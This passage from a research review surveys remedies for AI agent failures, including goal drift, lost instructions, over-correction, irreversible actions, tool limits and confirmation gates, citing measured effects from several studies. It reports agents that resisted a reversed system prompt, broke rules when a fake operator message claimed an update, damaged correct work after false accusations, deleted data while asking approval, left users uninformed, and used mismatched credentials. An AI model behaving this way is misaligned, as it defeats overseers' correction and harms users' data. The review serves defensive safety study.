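### Clearer wording and training against old patterns

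Wording the prompt more clearly takes little effort, and it nearly eliminated drift in the first fund experiments. It is less reliable once the context contains a long record of the wrong behavior. Menon and colleagues found that a more explicit prompt helped some model families recover from inherited drift but not others.

Training can address that record more directly. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems in which the user supplied the conditions one at a time or corrected false ones. They selected problems that the models usually solved when given all the information at once. GPT-4o, acting as judge, traced 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers to the model's earlier replies.

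The researchers then rewarded a model for correct final answers, and also for answers to which its original version would have assigned a high probability if it had received everything in a single message. This trained the model to respond as if the confusing conversation had not taken place. Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 0.652 to 0.784, compared with 0.731 for standard reinforcement learning. Although the training used only math problems, its score on code rose from 0.370 to 0.552.

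The trained models still used the conversation, mostly staying close to their earlier replies when these had led to correct answers and departing from them more often when they had not. The same training might therefore reduce both self-conditioning and drift that comes from imitating past actions. But Chen and colleagues tested only conversations with a known right answer, and an AI fund manager that keeps its old stocks may be harder to correct.

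### If an instruction was lost

The remedy for a lost instruction has the clearest measured effect. In *Governance Decay*, Chen had the harness store each rule outside the summary and restore it word for word after every compaction. Violations fell from 30% of runs to none across all seven models. The stored rule took about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents also completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague when the rule banned only outside addresses.

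Keeping the oldest turn of the conversation intact also prevented violations, because the rule was in that turn. This would not protect rules that users add later. Storing rules separately works for those too, if something can recognize them. The small model that extracted side constraints usually could.

### If the goal was wrong from the start

None of these measures helps if the agent had the wrong goal when the run began. A reminder repeats an instruction that the agent never followed in the intended sense, and rollback returns it to a point where it already had the wrong goal. The developer has to change the training. This was easy in CoinRun because the researchers knew which coincidence had misled the agent. Developers rarely know what misled a language model, and more training of the same kind can make the problem worse, as it apparently did for o3 in the study of reward-seeking by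 Højmark and colleagues.

### Where the remedies conflict

Clearing an agent's history removes bad examples that it might imitate, but it can also remove the user's rules. Storing the rules separately resolves much of this conflict, though it can reappear when an agent delegates work. In Bui's system, each helper agent starts with an empty history, which protects it from the main agent's mistakes. But a rule that the user mentioned in conversation would reach the helper only if the main agent included it in the assignment.

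Holding a goal firmly can also conflict with accepting correction. When Menon and colleagues reversed the system prompt, two models kept buying for profit. Both had shown little or no drift under pressure, so a developer who looked only at drift scores would have considered them dependable. GPT-5.1 did well on both tests, so a model can hold its goal and still accept a new one.

Stored rules raise the same problem. When a message in the conversation falsely claimed to be an update from the operator, Chen's agents broke a stored rule in 17% of runs. Labeling the rule as something no message could override reduced this to 10%. The label would also block a genuine change to the rule sent the same way, so users need a separate way to change stored rules.

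Being too easy to correct also causes errors. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents whose users falsely accused them of mistakes. Without safeguards, the agents often damaged correct work in response, with an over-correction rate of 41.9%.

Recovery training could also make an agent more persistent in pursuing a wrong goal. Li and Cai rewarded only the outcome of the task, so their results don't show what their agent would do if the task were a mistake. Persistence can be dangerous even when the goal is right. The PocketOS agent would have left the database alone if it had given up when the credentials didn't match.

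Zhao and Yu's method poses a related risk because it teaches agents to hesitate less. An unnecessary look around a simulated household wastes one turn, but looking before a deletion may reveal that a folder is full of links to live files. Nobody has tested whether agents trained this way check less before destructive actions.

### Measures that work under any diagnosis

Some safeguards work whether the agent has drifted, made a mistake or lost an instruction, because they don't depend on its judgment. The first is to limit what the agent can do. Bui's agent plans with read-only tools, and each helper agent is given only the tools on its list. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which tools the agent needs, and it can't do legitimate work that requires any others. Limits on tools also fail if the agent can read a nearby file containing a password that grants broad access.

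Backups limit the damage when an agent does something harmful within its permissions. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into those a system can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for, those that are difficult to recover from and those that are permanent. The paper warns that an undo command justifies letting an agent act alone only if the system has saved the earlier state and tested the recovery, and if restoring that state would not erase later work.

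*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or prompt cannot make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it. If a share $\rho$ of an agent's actions is free or easy to undo, a run of $n$ steps contains on average at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions that are not. With $\rho = 0.95$, that is 10 actions in a run of 200 steps. A better model could choose fewer such actions, but how hard each one is to undo depends only on the design of the tools, for example whether a deletion takes effect immediately or after 48 hours.

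Making actions reversible can also make agents less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated some of its tests with a reversible action in place of an irreversible one. In one test, 4 of 13 agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often. In another, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the problem in at most half of those runs, and users who don't know about a problem are unlikely to undo the action that caused it.

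Of these general safeguards, requiring confirmation before irreversible actions has the largest measured effect. In the false accusation experiments, a harness blocked destructive commands until the agent cited evidence from its files or the user confirmed a second time, which cut the over-correction rate from 41.9% to 11.9%. A written rule requiring such evidence lowered it nearly as much, to 13.2%, but an agent can lose or neglect a written rule. In the inbox experiment, a harness that enforced confirmation would also have stopped the agent that called the deletion tool while asking for approval.

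Approval requests take up the user's attention. *Can You Undo It?* reports that a policy based on reversibility covered more risky actions but slightly increased the number of approval requests for harmless ones. If 2% of the calls in a thousand-call run need approval, the user gets 20 requests, and the agent waits for an answer to each one. After approving 19 harmless deletions, the user may not read the twentieth request closely.
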